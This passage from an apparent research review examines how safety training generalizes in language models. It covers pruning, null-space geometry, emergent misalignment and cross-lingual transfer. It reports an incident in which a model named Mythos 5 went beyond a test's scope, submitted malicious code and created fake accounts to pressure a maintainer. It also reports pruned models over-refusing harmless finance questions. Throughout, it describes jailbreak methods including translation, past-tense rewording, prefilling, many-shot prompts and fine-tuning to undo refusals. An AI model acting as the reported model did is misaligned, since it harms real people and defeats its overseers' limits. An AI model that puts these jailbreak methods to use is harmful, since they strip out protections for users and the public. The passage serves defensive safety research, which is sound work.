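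Lee and colleagues generated the toxic continuations in the training data by steering GPT-2 with their toxicity probe, and Yang and colleagues did the same. DPO therefore trained the models to avoid text that was toxic in the sense the probe measures, so it isn't surprising that the changes line up with that probe. The models were also continuing text rather than answering requests, so the results may not apply to a model that refuses harmful requests.

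### Three methods in one artificial language

Jain and colleagues avoided having to define harm by inventing a language and choosing which requests in it were unsafe. Each request combines tasks with an object, as "design a bomb" does. A task token stands for a function that replaces each symbol with another, and the object is a string of 15 to 25 symbols produced by a grammar. The model must apply the functions to the string and output the result. After safety training, it should still do this for safe requests but output a "null" token, the equivalent of a refusal, for unsafe ones.

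Whether a request is unsafe depends on the combination of task and object. Designing a bomb is unsafe, but designing a bicycle or giving the history of bombs is not. Of the ten tasks used in safety training, two were always safe and two always unsafe. The other six were safe with one class of objects and unsafe with another. A model couldn't succeed just by blacklisting certain tasks or objects, although it could learn a list of forbidden combinations.

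The researchers trained a transformer with about three million weights on this language, then applied supervised safety training, DPO or unlearning. Supervised safety training taught the model to imitate refusals, which were represented by null tokens. DPO and unlearning also trained the model to produce null tokens, but penalized it for carrying out unsafe requests as well.

#### The null-space result

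Jain and colleagues compared a feedforward weight matrix $W$ from before safety training with the change $\Delta W$ that training made to it. The outputs of $\Delta W$ lay mostly in directions that $W$ itself could not produce. In linear algebra, these directions form the null space of $W^\top$. A two-dimensional example shows why this is useful:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

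$W$ keeps only the first coordinate of an activation, so its outputs lie on the horizontal axis. $\Delta W$ keeps only the second coordinate, and its outputs lie on the vertical axis.

Suppose a safe request has the activation $(1, 0)$ and an unsafe one has $(1, 1)$. Before training, $W$ maps both to $(1, 0)$, so later layers process them identically. After training, $W + \Delta W$ still maps the safe request to $(1, 0)$ but maps the unsafe one to $(1, 1)$. Later layers can now use the second coordinate to produce a null token for the unsafe request, and they process the safe request as before.

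The real result is less striking than the example because the matrix turns 192 numbers into 768. At least 576 of the 768 output dimensions were therefore already unused, and even a random change would fall mostly among them. Ordinary fine-tuning is a better comparison, and its changes fell less in those dimensions. $\Delta W$ also responded strongly to unsafe requests and hardly at all to safe ones, which chance would not explain.

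Jain and colleagues found similar geometry in Llama models. But they had to compare the pretrained models with the chat versions, because no instruction-tuned version without safety training had been officially released. The changes they found therefore reflect both instruction tuning and safety training.

#### Clusters and differences between methods

The measure of clustering was how much closer each request's activations were to the average for safe requests than to the average for unsafe ones. The separation was clearest in the later layers, and larger after DPO and unlearning than after supervised training. After DPO, a single direction accounted for 62% of the spread within the unsafe cluster, compared with 12% for the safe cluster. This pattern could come from a general representation of harm or from the setup, since every unsafe request had the same correct output.

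With all three methods, the models produced null tokens for almost all ordinary unsafe requests. The next table shows how accurately the models trained at the higher of two learning rates carried out three kinds of jailbroken request, so lower numbers are safer.

| Method | A safe task combined with an unsafe one | An object mixing the safe and unsafe classes | A new token for a familiar task |
|---|---|---|---|
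| Supervised | 88.1% | 100% | 100% |
| DPO | 31.5% | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| Unlearning | 27.1% | 98.3% | 98.5% |

Adding a penalty helped a lot when a request combined a safe task with an unsafe one, but hardly at all in the other two tests.

The new-token test is the most relevant to the two explanations. Before safety training, the model had learned two task tokens that each performed the same function as another token. Safety training left these two out, much as a developer might train only in English. Every method failed almost completely on them, with scores between 92% and 100% across both learning rates. If the suppression had acted on what a task does, it would have covered both tokens in each pair.

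This looks like surface-level suppression, at least in this model. However, a model this small may never have represented the paired tokens as the same function, which would have left the training no shared concept to act on. A large language model is much more likely to represent synonyms and translations similarly. The test therefore suggests that a penalty doesn't create a missing concept, but it isn't evidence that a penalty would bypass a concept the model already has.

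### Why evading inputs look safe

$\Delta W$ acts only on the part of an activation that it is sensitive to. In the two-dimensional example, if a jailbreak gives an unsafe request the activation $(1, 0.1)$, training leaves that activation unchanged, right next to the safe request's, so later layers process the unsafe request as safe. Successful jailbreaks in Jain and colleagues' models likewise had activations similar to those of safe requests, and $\Delta W$ barely affected them.

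The researchers analyzed only the jailbreaks that succeeded, so some of this resemblance was to be expected, because a request that a model treats as safe should look safe somewhere inside it. Their intervention is better evidence. When they multiplied $\Delta W$ by a factor greater than one, the model with supervised safety training became more resistant to jailbreaks and still handled safe requests well. In the example, tripling $\Delta W$ moves the jailbreak to $(1, 0.3)$ and leaves the safe request where it was. Apparently some of the jailbroken requests still carried a weak version of the signal that the model had learned to detect in training.

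The second coordinate may measure harm, in which case the jailbreak has hidden the harm from the model, or it may measure resemblance to the training requests, in which case the jailbreak has only avoided familiar phrasing. Both cases would produce the same clusters and the same null-space result, so the geometry can't distinguish between them.

### Why the size of a change doesn't settle it

Reinforcement learning also seems to change only 5% to 30% of a model's parameters, according to a finding by Mukherjee and colleagues cited in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026). A partial change like this is consistent with both explanations, since training could be superficial and depend on narrow cues, or it could reuse a concept-level representation that the model already has.

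Changes of the same size can also have different effects. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, the version with safety-related data in its late pretraining kept more of its refusals than another version, although DPO changed both by about the same amount, roughly 0.17% per layer. (The size comparison comes from a single training run.)

A large gradient can teach a model something narrow. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) compared the gradients that different target answers to harmful requests produced in Llama-3-8B. The gradient for a stock refusal was eight times as large as the gradient for a safe answer written for the specific request. The refusal gradient was about as large as the gradient for an unrelated stock sentence, and pointed partly in the same direction (cosine 0.30). These measurements covered only the output layer and four requests,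 and the differences may partly reflect answer length.

In a separate experiment, the same researchers trained models to respond to harmful requests with either the stock refusal or the unrelated sentence. Within about 100 training steps, the models also gave these responses to harmful requests they hadn't seen. The unrelated sentence has nothing to do with harm, so the models probably already had some way of recognizing these requests, and training attached a new response to it. The new requests came from the same dataset, though, so the models could have been recognizing their style.

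The effect of training on stock refusals also wore off faster. After further fine-tuning on harmless data, the rate of harmful answers rose from 42% to 80% in the Llama model trained on stock refusals, and from 35% to 61% in the one trained on specific safe answers.

The geometry in Jain and colleagues' study also appears in training without penalties. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained models to imitate refusals using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. The correction lay largely outside the main directions of the original weights, more so than corrections learned from code or financial data. Imitation also reduced attack success on a jailbreak benchmark more than DPO did. On Qwen2.5-7B, attack success fell from 40.1% to 7.8% with imitation and to 29.4% with DPO. On Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from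 18.3% to 0.5% with imitation and to 11.2% with DPO. The training requests were jailbreaks, the kind of example that imitation training had lacked in the theft-to-bomb experiment.

The direction of a weight change may be more informative than its size. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) found that the weight changes it compared differed mainly by training objective. But a model could meet the same objective through either a general concept or a collection of cues.

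The weaker parts of a weight change may also matter for transfer. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, split the change DPO made to each weight matrix into its 16 strongest directions and a remainder. Adding only the strongest directions to the original model reproduced most of the visible change in behavior, while adding only the remainder did almost nothing. But a model trained only along the strongest directions did worse than one trained without that restriction, especially on unfamiliar tasks. The evidence is mixed, because in one of two runs, adding only the strongest directions from a finished model gave better results on unfamiliar tasks than adding the complete change. These tasks had checkable answers and did not involve safety, so it is unknown whether the transfer of harmlessness also depends on the weaker directions.

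## Do different kinds of harmful answer share a mechanism that can be removed?

Deleting weights is a more direct test of which behaviors depend on them than comparing weights before and after training, which shows only how much they changed. Orgad and colleagues deleted at most about one weight in 100,000 from three chat models and found that the weights used to produce one kind of harmful answer also helped produce other kinds. Penalizing one kind during training could therefore suppress others through the weights they share. But the pruned models could still recognize harmful requests, so these weights seem to help produce harmful answers rather than represent a concept of harm that the whole model relies on.

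### How to find the weights

Take a harmful answer $y^-$ to a request $x$, and let $\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)$, which rises as the answer becomes less likely. To a first approximation, setting a weight $W$ to zero changes $\mathcal{L}$ by $-W\,\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial W$. Orgad and colleagues gave each weight the score

$$I(W) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^-)}\left[W\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W}\right]$$

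A negative score means that deleting the weight would make harmful answers less likely, so the weight helps to produce them. A positive score means that the weight makes them less likely. For example, if a weight is 0.5 and the derivative is −0.2, the score is −0.1, and deleting the weight raises the loss by about 0.1.

The same derivative appears in a penalty on harmful answers. A penalty step of size $\eta$ changes $W$ by $+\eta\,\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial W$. When the score is negative, the weight and the derivative have opposite signs, so the step moves the weight toward zero. With $\eta = 0.01$, the weight in the example goes from 0.5 to 0.498. Pruning sets a few such weights to zero, while a penalty nudges nearly every weight in the model. If malware and hate speech depend on the same weights, a penalty on malware answers should shrink some of the weights that hate speech needs. (This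 follows from the formulas, but the pruning experiments didn't test it.)

The harmful answers came from the models themselves. The researchers disabled each model's refusals and had it answer 412 requests from AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful instructions. They then scored every weight a second time on 412 harmless instructions and answers from a dataset called Alpaca, this time ignoring the sign, and protected the weights that mattered most there. The weights to delete were

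$$S(p,q) = S_{\text{harm}}(q) \setminus S_{\text{benign}}(p)$$

where $S_{\text{harm}}(q)$ is the share $q$ of weights with the most negative scores on harmful answers, and $S_{\text{benign}}(p)$ is the share $p$ that matter most for harmless ones. The protected list was 10 to 18 times as long as the list of candidates. What remained was about 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's parameters, or some 40,000 to 80,000 weights out of 8 billion.

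### What pruning did to harmful answers

The main tests used requests from a different benchmark, HEx-PHI, in five categories: adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and privacy violation. The StrongREJECT classifier scored each answer from 0 to 1. It gives high scores only to answers with specific, usable information, so a model can't score high just by failing to refuse.

The table gives average harmfulness before and after pruning under three attacks. The many-example attack fills the prompt with 256 harmful exchanges and uses requests from HarmBench instead of HEx-PHI.

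| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated requests with an English jailbreak prompt | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| Many harmful examples in the prompt | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |

The translation result matters most for choosing between the two explanations. The requests were in English and nine other languages, including Thai, Bengali and Swahili. AdvBench is in English, so pruning weights that only supported particular English phrases shouldn't have had much effect on answers in Thai. However, the jailbreak prompt was in English and may have led to some answers in English. Without that prompt, pruning still reduced harmfulness in every language, but the scores were already low, averaging 0.085 on Llama before pruning and 0.005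 after.

The strongest attack combined disabled refusals with prefilling. On HEx-PHI, pruning lowered Llama's score under this attack from 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned Qwen-32B scored 0.46. On held-out AdvBench requests, which resemble the ones used to choose the weights, pruning could cut harmfulness under the same attack by 92% to 97%. The comparison is rough because the two sets of figures may come from different pruning settings, but it suggests that the deleted weights were partly specific to the kinds of requests and answers in AdvBench.

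### From one kind of harm to another

Orgad and colleagues chose which weights to prune using harmful answers from one category, then measured the effect on another. When testing malware and privacy, they excluded requests that belonged to both, such as requests for malware that steals personal data, from the pruning data. They also checked the test categories by hand. Pruning on any single category substantially reduced harmful answers in all the others. For instance, pruning on malware also reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm.

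In all three models, the sets of weights found with different harm categories also overlapped more with each other than with a set found using trivia questions. The ripple effect would require such overlap if it worked through weights used for many harms.

*Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), a separate study of pruning, reports a similarly broad effect. Unsafe answers to HarmBench requests fell from 137 across six categories to 7, all of them misinformation. The penalty in the theft-to-bomb experiment was also less effective on persuasive writing. In another comparison, pruning raised over-refusal on two of the three models, from 42.5% to 65.0% in the worse case. These figures don't show whether weights found with one kind of harm affect another.

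Different kinds of harmful answer probably share only part of their mechanism. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) finds that some categories have their own harm signals in addition to a general one. For refusal, *Perturbation Probing* (2026) lists the 20 neurons that matter most for safety in Qwen3-4B. Most of them also mattered for requests about suicide, but the most important one was not in the top 500 for those requests. A penalty that acted mainly on neurons like that one would transfer less evenly across harms than the average overlap suggests.

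### Could any small deletion do this?

Three controls help to rule out simpler explanations. In the first, the researchers deleted random weights, matched to the real set in number, location and size, and neither harmfulness nor general ability changed. That shows the choice of weights matters, but this control is easy to pass because most individual weights in a large model can be deleted without visible effect.

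A stricter comparison is to delete the next-ranked weights, which also scored highly on harmful answers. Deleting them reduced harmfulness, but less than deleting the top set did, and the gap was larger under stronger attacks and in the larger models. The ranking is therefore informative, but there is no sharp boundary around a "harm module", because the weights just below the cutoff also contribute to harmful answers.

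The last control tests whether the method can isolate any ability it is applied to. Orgad and colleagues tried it on factual knowledge, using 1,000 trivia questions. As factual accuracy fell, harmful answers got worse at roughly the same rate. The researchers conclude that the method can't cleanly remove every ability, though they allow that it may be able to remove others besides harmful answers. The comparison is lenient because factual recall is about as broad an ability as a language model has, and writing malware depends on it, not the other way around. A narrower behavior, such as writing horoscopes, might be as easy to remove as harmful answers.

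### Where in the model is it?

A small set of weights can still be spread across many layers. To test whether a few layers were enough, the researchers deleted only the chosen weights within a limited range of layers. For refusal, which they disabled with a different set of weights, five to seven consecutive layers were enough to match the full effect. For harmful answers in Llama, the narrowest range that worked covered half the network, and in the two Qwen models even half wasn't enough. Refusal therefore seems to depend on a few layers, while harmful answers seem to depend on many small contributions across much of the network.

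A study from the same month puts the mechanism somewhere more specific. Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, used causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through a given part of a model. They took pairs of requests such as "Write a tutorial on how to make an bomb" and the same sentence with "book". They ran the harmful request, replaced the activations of one component $M$ with those from the harmless request, and calculated

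$$\text{IE}(M) = \lVert P_{\text{harm}} - P_{\text{safe}} \rVert_1 - \lVert P^{*}_{\text{harm}}(M) - P_{\text{safe}} \rVert_1$$

Here $P_{\text{harm}}$ and $P_{\text{safe}}$ are the next-token probabilities for the two requests, and $P^{*}_{\text{harm}}(M)$ is the result after the replacement. A positive value means the replacement moved the prediction toward the harmless one. In six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, the effect was largest in the late layers' feedforward blocks. It was near zero in most attention blocks and negative in the final layer. Ganguli and Moraffah conclude that late feedforward blocks produce harmful content and that a few neurons at the end act as a gate.

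This fits poorly with the pruning results on Llama. Deleting the chosen weights in the first half of the network reduced harmfulness from 0.67 to 0.41, close to the 0.35 from deleting all of them, while deleting those in the second half left it unchanged. But the pruning study tested whether a model could write a whole harmful answer, while the mediation study measured only effects on the next token, which late layers naturally influence most.

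The mediation study also may not isolate harm. Replacing "bomb" with "book" changes the topic as well as the harm, and in one worked case it changed the top predicted token from "calor" to "shelter", which is neither a refusal nor the start of a harmful answer. In the whole-layer tests, replacing everything a layer passes on should have made the prediction identical to the harmless one at every layer, so values near zero or below it suggest that the replacement was only partial or that the tokens of the two requests were misaligned. The evidence for a sparse gate is that no small group of neurons had a significant effect, which would more naturally suggest that the effect is spread out. The study also doesn't compare types of harm, so it doesn't show whether harmful answers about bombs depend on the same late blocks as hate speech.

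### Imitation and preference training in OLMo 3

Pruning can also show whether safety training creates the separation between harmful and harmless answers or whether the separation exists beforehand. With factual accuracy allowed to fall by at most 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale, pruning could cut Llama-3.1-8B's harmfulness under prefilling by 47.5% in the pretrained model and by 92.2% in the chat model. Mistral showed a similar gap, but the reduction in the Qwen models was about 93% even before instruction tuning. Orgad and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pretraining data contained examples of refusal, since the pretrained models refused 40% to 48% of harmful requests even under prefilling.

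The open model OLMo 3 can be studied more closely because its developers released a checkpoint after each training stage. The table shows the largest reduction in harmfulness from pruning under each of three limits on lost accuracy. The researchers had disabled refusals and used prefilling, so the reductions can't come only from strengthening the usual refusal.

| Checkpoint | Harmfulness before pruning | Loss up to 0.05 | Loss up to 0.10 | Loss up to 0.20 |
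|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.60 | 38.5% | 38.5% | 55.1% |
| DPO | 0.64 | 83.1% | 94.1% | 97.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.62 | 72.8% | 95.6% | 97.8% |

This is the closest evidence available on whether imitation and preference training organize harmful answers differently inside a model. After supervised fine-tuning, most of the ability to write harmful answers was still mixed up with ordinary abilities, but after DPO, pruning could remove nearly all of it with a moderate loss of ordinary abilities. All three checkpoints were about equally harmful under this attack before pruning, so the difference isn't explained by the later ones starting out less harmful.

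The result depends on how much lost accuracy one accepts. The first version of the paper set its limits relative to each model's own accuracy, and at a loss of up to 10% the reductions were 29.2%, 36.6% and 29.3%. OLMo's accuracy before pruning was only about 0.44, so that limit allows a loss of about 0.04. The advantage of DPO thus appears at a loss somewhere between 0.04 and 0.05. A loss of 0.10 is more than a fifth of the model's correct answers, so pruning at that limit is hardly selective.

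The difference also shouldn't be attributed to penalties on harmful answers. DPO came after supervised fine-tuning, so its checkpoint had both kinds of training and more training overall, on different data. The DPO data also wasn't mainly about safety. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that OLMo 3's DPO stage used 125,000 pairs in which a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one, another 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations. Most of the penalty therefore fell on weak answers rather than harmful ones. Some pairs may still have contrasted a refusal with a harmful answer, but it's unclear how many.

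Such general data could have produced the separation. The same DPO stage more than doubled the rate at which the model went along with users' opinions, which suggests that comparisons between strong and weak answers can change behavior they aren't about.

The reinforcement learning stage doesn't isolate the effect of a harm penalty either. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), its roughly 172,000 prompts covered instruction following, mathematics, code and general chat, with no safety category. Orgad and colleagues note that this stage didn't train refusal further, which would explain why its results in the table are so similar to DPO's. Under prefilling alone, the unpruned model's harmfulness fell from 0.59 to 0.28 with DPO and rose to 0.45 after reinforcement learning. Orgad and colleagues leave open whether DPO itself causes the separation or whether longer training of another kind would have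 the same effect.

Model size also seems to matter. Among Qwen2.5 chat models, the researchers couldn't separate harmful answers from general ability at 1.5 billion parameters. They could at 7 billion, but with a significant loss of general ability, and the separation was cleanest at 14 and 32 billion. Results from very small models, like the artificial-language experiments in the previous section, may therefore understate how much harmful answers have in common in larger models.

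### What the pruned models could still do

After pruning, the models lost the ability to write harmful answers but mostly kept the ability to judge harm. Llama still identified essentially all harmful requests as harmful, and Qwen-14B identified 90%, down from 99%. The quality of their explanations of why a request was harmful, rated from 1 to 5, fell from 4.6 to 4.2 for Llama and from 5.0 to 3.9 for Qwen-14B.

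The researchers got these results by prefilling the answers. Without prefilling, the pruned models refused almost every request for an explanation. Llama's refusal rate on these requests rose from 50% before pruning to 100%, and Qwen-14B's rose from 1% to 99%. Llama also called 32% of harmless requests harmful, up from 2%. The pruned models still had the knowledge, but it was harder to elicit and somewhat less accurate.

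Refusal also spread to nearby topics. The test used finance because models learn to refuse some financial requests, such as those about insider trading. On harmless finance questions, the unpruned Llama refused 2.3% of the time and the pruned one 70.1%. The pruned Qwen models rarely refused, but the 14B model began 73% of its answers with an apology and the 32B model 46%. Neither had apologized before pruning. One plausible reason for the extra refusals is that removing support for one kind of answer makes the alternatives more likely, and on such topics the main alternative is a refusal.

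This spillover fits poorly with the idea that the deleted weights respond to harm, because advice about a pension is harmless and only resembles something the model has learned to refuse. Standard benchmarks did not reveal the problem, and the pruned models did about as well as before on most of them.

Pruning also does not erase what a model knows. Fine-tuning a pruned model on just 30 harmful examples partly restored its harmful answers as measured by StrongREJECT, though this score may overstate the recovery. A second language model rated how useful the restored answers would be to someone with bad intentions, and many scored low, so the format of a harmful answer apparently came back more easily than its content. For example, when asked after this fine-tuning to develop a tool for generating fake reviews, the unpruned model described the tool's features in detail, while the pruned model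 gave only a name and a one-sentence description.

### Emergent misalignment

If a single mechanism produced bad behavior, deleting it should also prevent emergent misalignment, the tendency of a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples to behave badly when asked unrelated, innocent questions. Orgad and colleagues produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad medical advice, reckless advice about extreme sports, or risky financial advice. When asked how to make money quickly, one model trained on the sports advice recommended counterfeit goods and fake reviews.

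They then repeated the training on models from which they had first deleted the weights for harmful answers. This reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and by much less than deleting weights chosen using the bad advice itself, which reduced it substantially. In most cases, the weights chosen using one kind of bad advice worked about as well for another. Deleting them limited how far the behavior spread, but the models still learned to give the narrow bad advice just as well as before.

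There seem to be at least two shared mechanisms, one for answering harmful requests and one for the spread of bad advice. The paper's first version argued that the compression of harmful abilities into a few weights explains emergent misalignment. The later version treats the two as distinct, and its title no longer calls the mechanism "unified". This seems right, because helping a burglar is doing what the user asked, while recommending fraud to someone short of money is not.

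Other research also connects emergent misalignment to something like a character the model adopts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarizes findings that separately trained models converge on nearly the same direction in activation space and that different narrow tasks change overlapping sets of parameters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that strengthening single features linked to such personas could cause a well-behaved model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and that steering could also return misaligned models to nearly normal behavior.

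They traced the features to web documents about subjects such as villains and domination. Fine-tuning models on those documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on instruction-and-answer pairs based on the same content did. Even a very general change in behavior can therefore depend on a surface property of the training data, in this case whether it has the form of an assistant's answers.

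### A concept of harm or a style of compliance?

The pruning results show that different harmful answers depend on some of the same weights. This could be because the answers are harmful, or because they are written in a similar way.

Some evidence counts against the idea that pruning removed only a simple style of answering. Alpaca consists of ordinary instructions with compliant answers, so the list of weights protected from pruning should include most of those needed for agreeing to a request or writing numbered steps. The pruned models also failed to give harmful answers when the attacker supplied a compliant opening, so pruning removed more than "Sure, here is". The effect also carried over, at least in part, to other languages.

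These checks don't rule out an explanation based on a narrower style. Each model, with its refusals disabled, wrote all of its own harmful answers to AdvBench requests, which are mostly blunt commands. Its answers would share its habits in complying with such commands, whether the topic is malware or hate speech. Because the score averages over answers, a weight that helps a little with all of them can outrank one that is essential to a few. Separating the data by topic doesn't remove this problem. Some of the deleted weights may have served such habits, which would explain the weaker results on HEx-PHI under the strongest attack.

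The same ambiguity arises in research on refusals. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) identifies 48 to 130 neurons per model whose removal makes refusals less frequent, but cautions that removing them might eliminate the decision to refuse or only its usual phrasing. In *Perturbation Probing*, removing the top 50 safety neurons changed the template of the model's responses but produced no harmful content.

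The weights may also serve a function other than harm or style. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, applied similar pruning to sycophancy, the tendency of models to defer to a user's false beliefs. Deleting a tiny set of weights made models less sycophantic and left their benchmark scores largely intact, but it also made the models less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. Although these weights were found using data labeled as sycophancy, they supported a general ability to revise an answer in light of new information.

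"Harm" could be a label of the same kind. The weights might instead help a model answer any request it has learned to treat with caution, whether for malware, hate speech or harmless financial advice. This would explain why the models refuse financial questions and why they can still recognize harm, neither of which fits well with the removal of a concept of harm. A penalty could still spread across many kinds of harmful answer, but it might not reach a harm that the model had never learned to treat with caution. Nobody has tested this reading directly. One test would be to choose weights using harmless answers on sensitive topics, written by the same model with its refusals disabled, and see whether deleting those weights reduces harmful answers just as much.

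## Does safety training follow the meaning of a request or its wording?

Safety training follows partly the meaning of a request and partly its wording. Safety training in English can make a model less toxic in Korean, which suppressing English phrases would not explain. But a safety-trained model may answer a harmful request once it is rephrased, or refuse a harmless one because it contains an alarming word. To separate the effects of meaning and wording, researchers either reword a request while keeping it harmful or remove the harm while keeping the wording.

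### English-only training against toxic text

In the research on toxic neurons, a direction built from five English swear words reduced toxicity about as much as DPO did, so DPO might have been suppressing little more than vocabulary. Translation is a good test of this because it changes the swear words but keeps the insulting meaning.

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, ran DPO on the 24,576 English pairs that Lee and colleagues had used, then tested the models in 17 languages. The models wrote 25 short continuations of each provocative prompt, and an automated service scored them for toxicity. The table gives the chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic, averaged over the languages.

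| Model | Before DPO | After English-only DPO |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM, 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM, 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2, 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23, 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The two smallest models improved most, probably because the researchers trained every weight in them. In the larger models, the researchers trained only small add-on matrices, equal to less than 2% of the weights. The continuations became a little less fluent, but the models didn't reach these scores by writing gibberish.

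To explain the transfer, Li and colleagues looked at mGPT's neurons. They trained a toxicity probe on English comments, took the 100 value vectors closest to it, and kept the 36 whose neurons were active on toxic English prompts. Some of these vectors promoted words on one subject in several languages, such as sexual terms in English, Spanish and Russian. Turning down these 36 of the model's 196,608 neurons cut average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. Turning up four of them made the model continue "I want to" with obscenities in English, Chinese, French and Spanish. After DPO, the 36 neurons were less active in every language.

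Li and colleagues conclude that DPO transfers because it suppresses these multilingual neurons. Their intervention shows that the neurons can control toxicity in many languages, but it doesn't measure how much of DPO's effect comes from suppressing them. In the models Yang and colleagues studied, the most toxic neurons accounted for only a small part of that effect, so the transfer may also depend on small changes throughout the network.

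Toxicity tended to fall more in languages with higher accuracy on a test called sentence retrieval. The test measures how often the English translation of a sentence in another language can be identified from the model's activations alone. High accuracy means that the model represents the two languages similarly. Across languages, retrieval accuracy on 200 toxic prompts had a correlation of 0.73 with the percentage drop in toxicity.

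This would be expected if the training acts through a shared representation. However, the largest drops were in Romance and Germanic languages, which share an alphabet and many related words with English, so shared spelling could account for part of the correlation. The smallest drops were in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, for which mGPT had the least pretraining text. Toxicity still fell in Hindi and Korean, which is hard to explain on a purely surface-level account because neither language shares its script with English.

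### Refusals cross languages less reliably

Studies published before Li and colleagues' paper had found the opposite for refusing malicious requests. Refusals learned mostly in English carried over poorly to other languages, even Chinese, which has plenty of training text.

More recent results are mixed. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports attack success rates for models whose safety training used only high-resource languages, meaning those with abundant text. On one multilingual benchmark, the rate was 1.16% for Gemma-2-9B and 5.88% for Qwen3-8B. On a second, Qwen3-8B's rate was 23.39%. Adding training data in other languages made safety training transfer more stably across languages.

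A model may have a working refusal mechanism that harmful requests don't trigger when they are written in a language with little training text. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-14B complied with 92% of harmful requests in Tajik. Adding the refusal direction computed from English prompts lowered compliance to 43% in Tajik and to 1% in Belarusian. The English direction therefore works in both languages, but much less well in Tajik, whose representations in the model are probably less similar to English than Belarusian's are.

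*PowerBench* (2026) describes another 2026 study of activations in four open models. The results suggested that the models encode the meaning of harmful prompts in four African languages but do not route them to the refusal mechanism learned in English. If that is right, the models represent the harm, but safety training has failed to connect it to refusal in those languages.

*Same violence, different answer* (2026) outlines two accounts of why models refuse less reliably when requests are translated. The first is that safety training generalizes poorly beyond the languages it used. The second is that multilingual models tend to process text through English-like representations, and safety training in English carries over to other languages through them. The two accounts seem compatible. Training could carry over to the extent that a language shares those representations, and developers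 would need more data for languages that don't.

It's less clear why toxicity training transferred better than refusal training. The toxicity study covered only languages that its scoring service supported, which excluded the low-resource ones where refusals fail most. Toxicity training also changes what a model writes, while a refusal depends on the model reacting to a request. Finally, DPO penalizes toxic text directly, while much refusal training relies at least partly on imitation. Because the studies differ in all three respects, comparing them can't show that the penalty caused the better transfer.

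### Rewording, and moving from chat to agent tasks

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) found that rewording harmful requests in the past tense, without changing the language, got past the refusals of many leading models of the time. They also found that adding reworded examples to one model's training largely prevented this.

Agent tasks differ from chat in more than the wording of requests. An agent takes a series of actions with software tools, so its actions can do harm even when nobody has made a harmful request.

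In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, by asking it to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI ran the test with internet access and without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its generally released models. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's scope and affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

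In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated the situation and also questioned Mythos 5 about it. The model frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. During the task, it often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. Models from other companies showed similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

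This incident resembles cases in which a model recognizes a request as harmful and accepts it anyway. A model can judge an action correctly in conversation without that judgment controlling what it does. But the incident is weak evidence about how safety training generalizes, because the investigation compared answers with actions, not a model before and after safety training. The direct question may also have prompted an assessment that the model never made while it was working. If so, the model's representation of harm could have been inactive during the attack, and a penalty that acts through that representation would have had no effect.

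### Harmless requests about the same things

The second kind of test removes the harm from a request and keeps the rest. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write a harmless version of each harmful request in a safety-training set. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open one and retrieve documents legally. They call these harmless versions refusal triggers.

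GPT-4o then rewrote each harmless version three times, moving further from the original. The first rewrite kept every object and action but could use different words, the second could leave out one detail, and the third could leave out several. The table shows how often a Llama 3 model refused these harmless requests before and after refusal imitation. (The model was an "uncensored" one, whose earlier safety training someone had removed.)

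| Harmless request | Before training | Harmful examples only | 20% weight on harmful examples, 80% on harmless ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the harmful original | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
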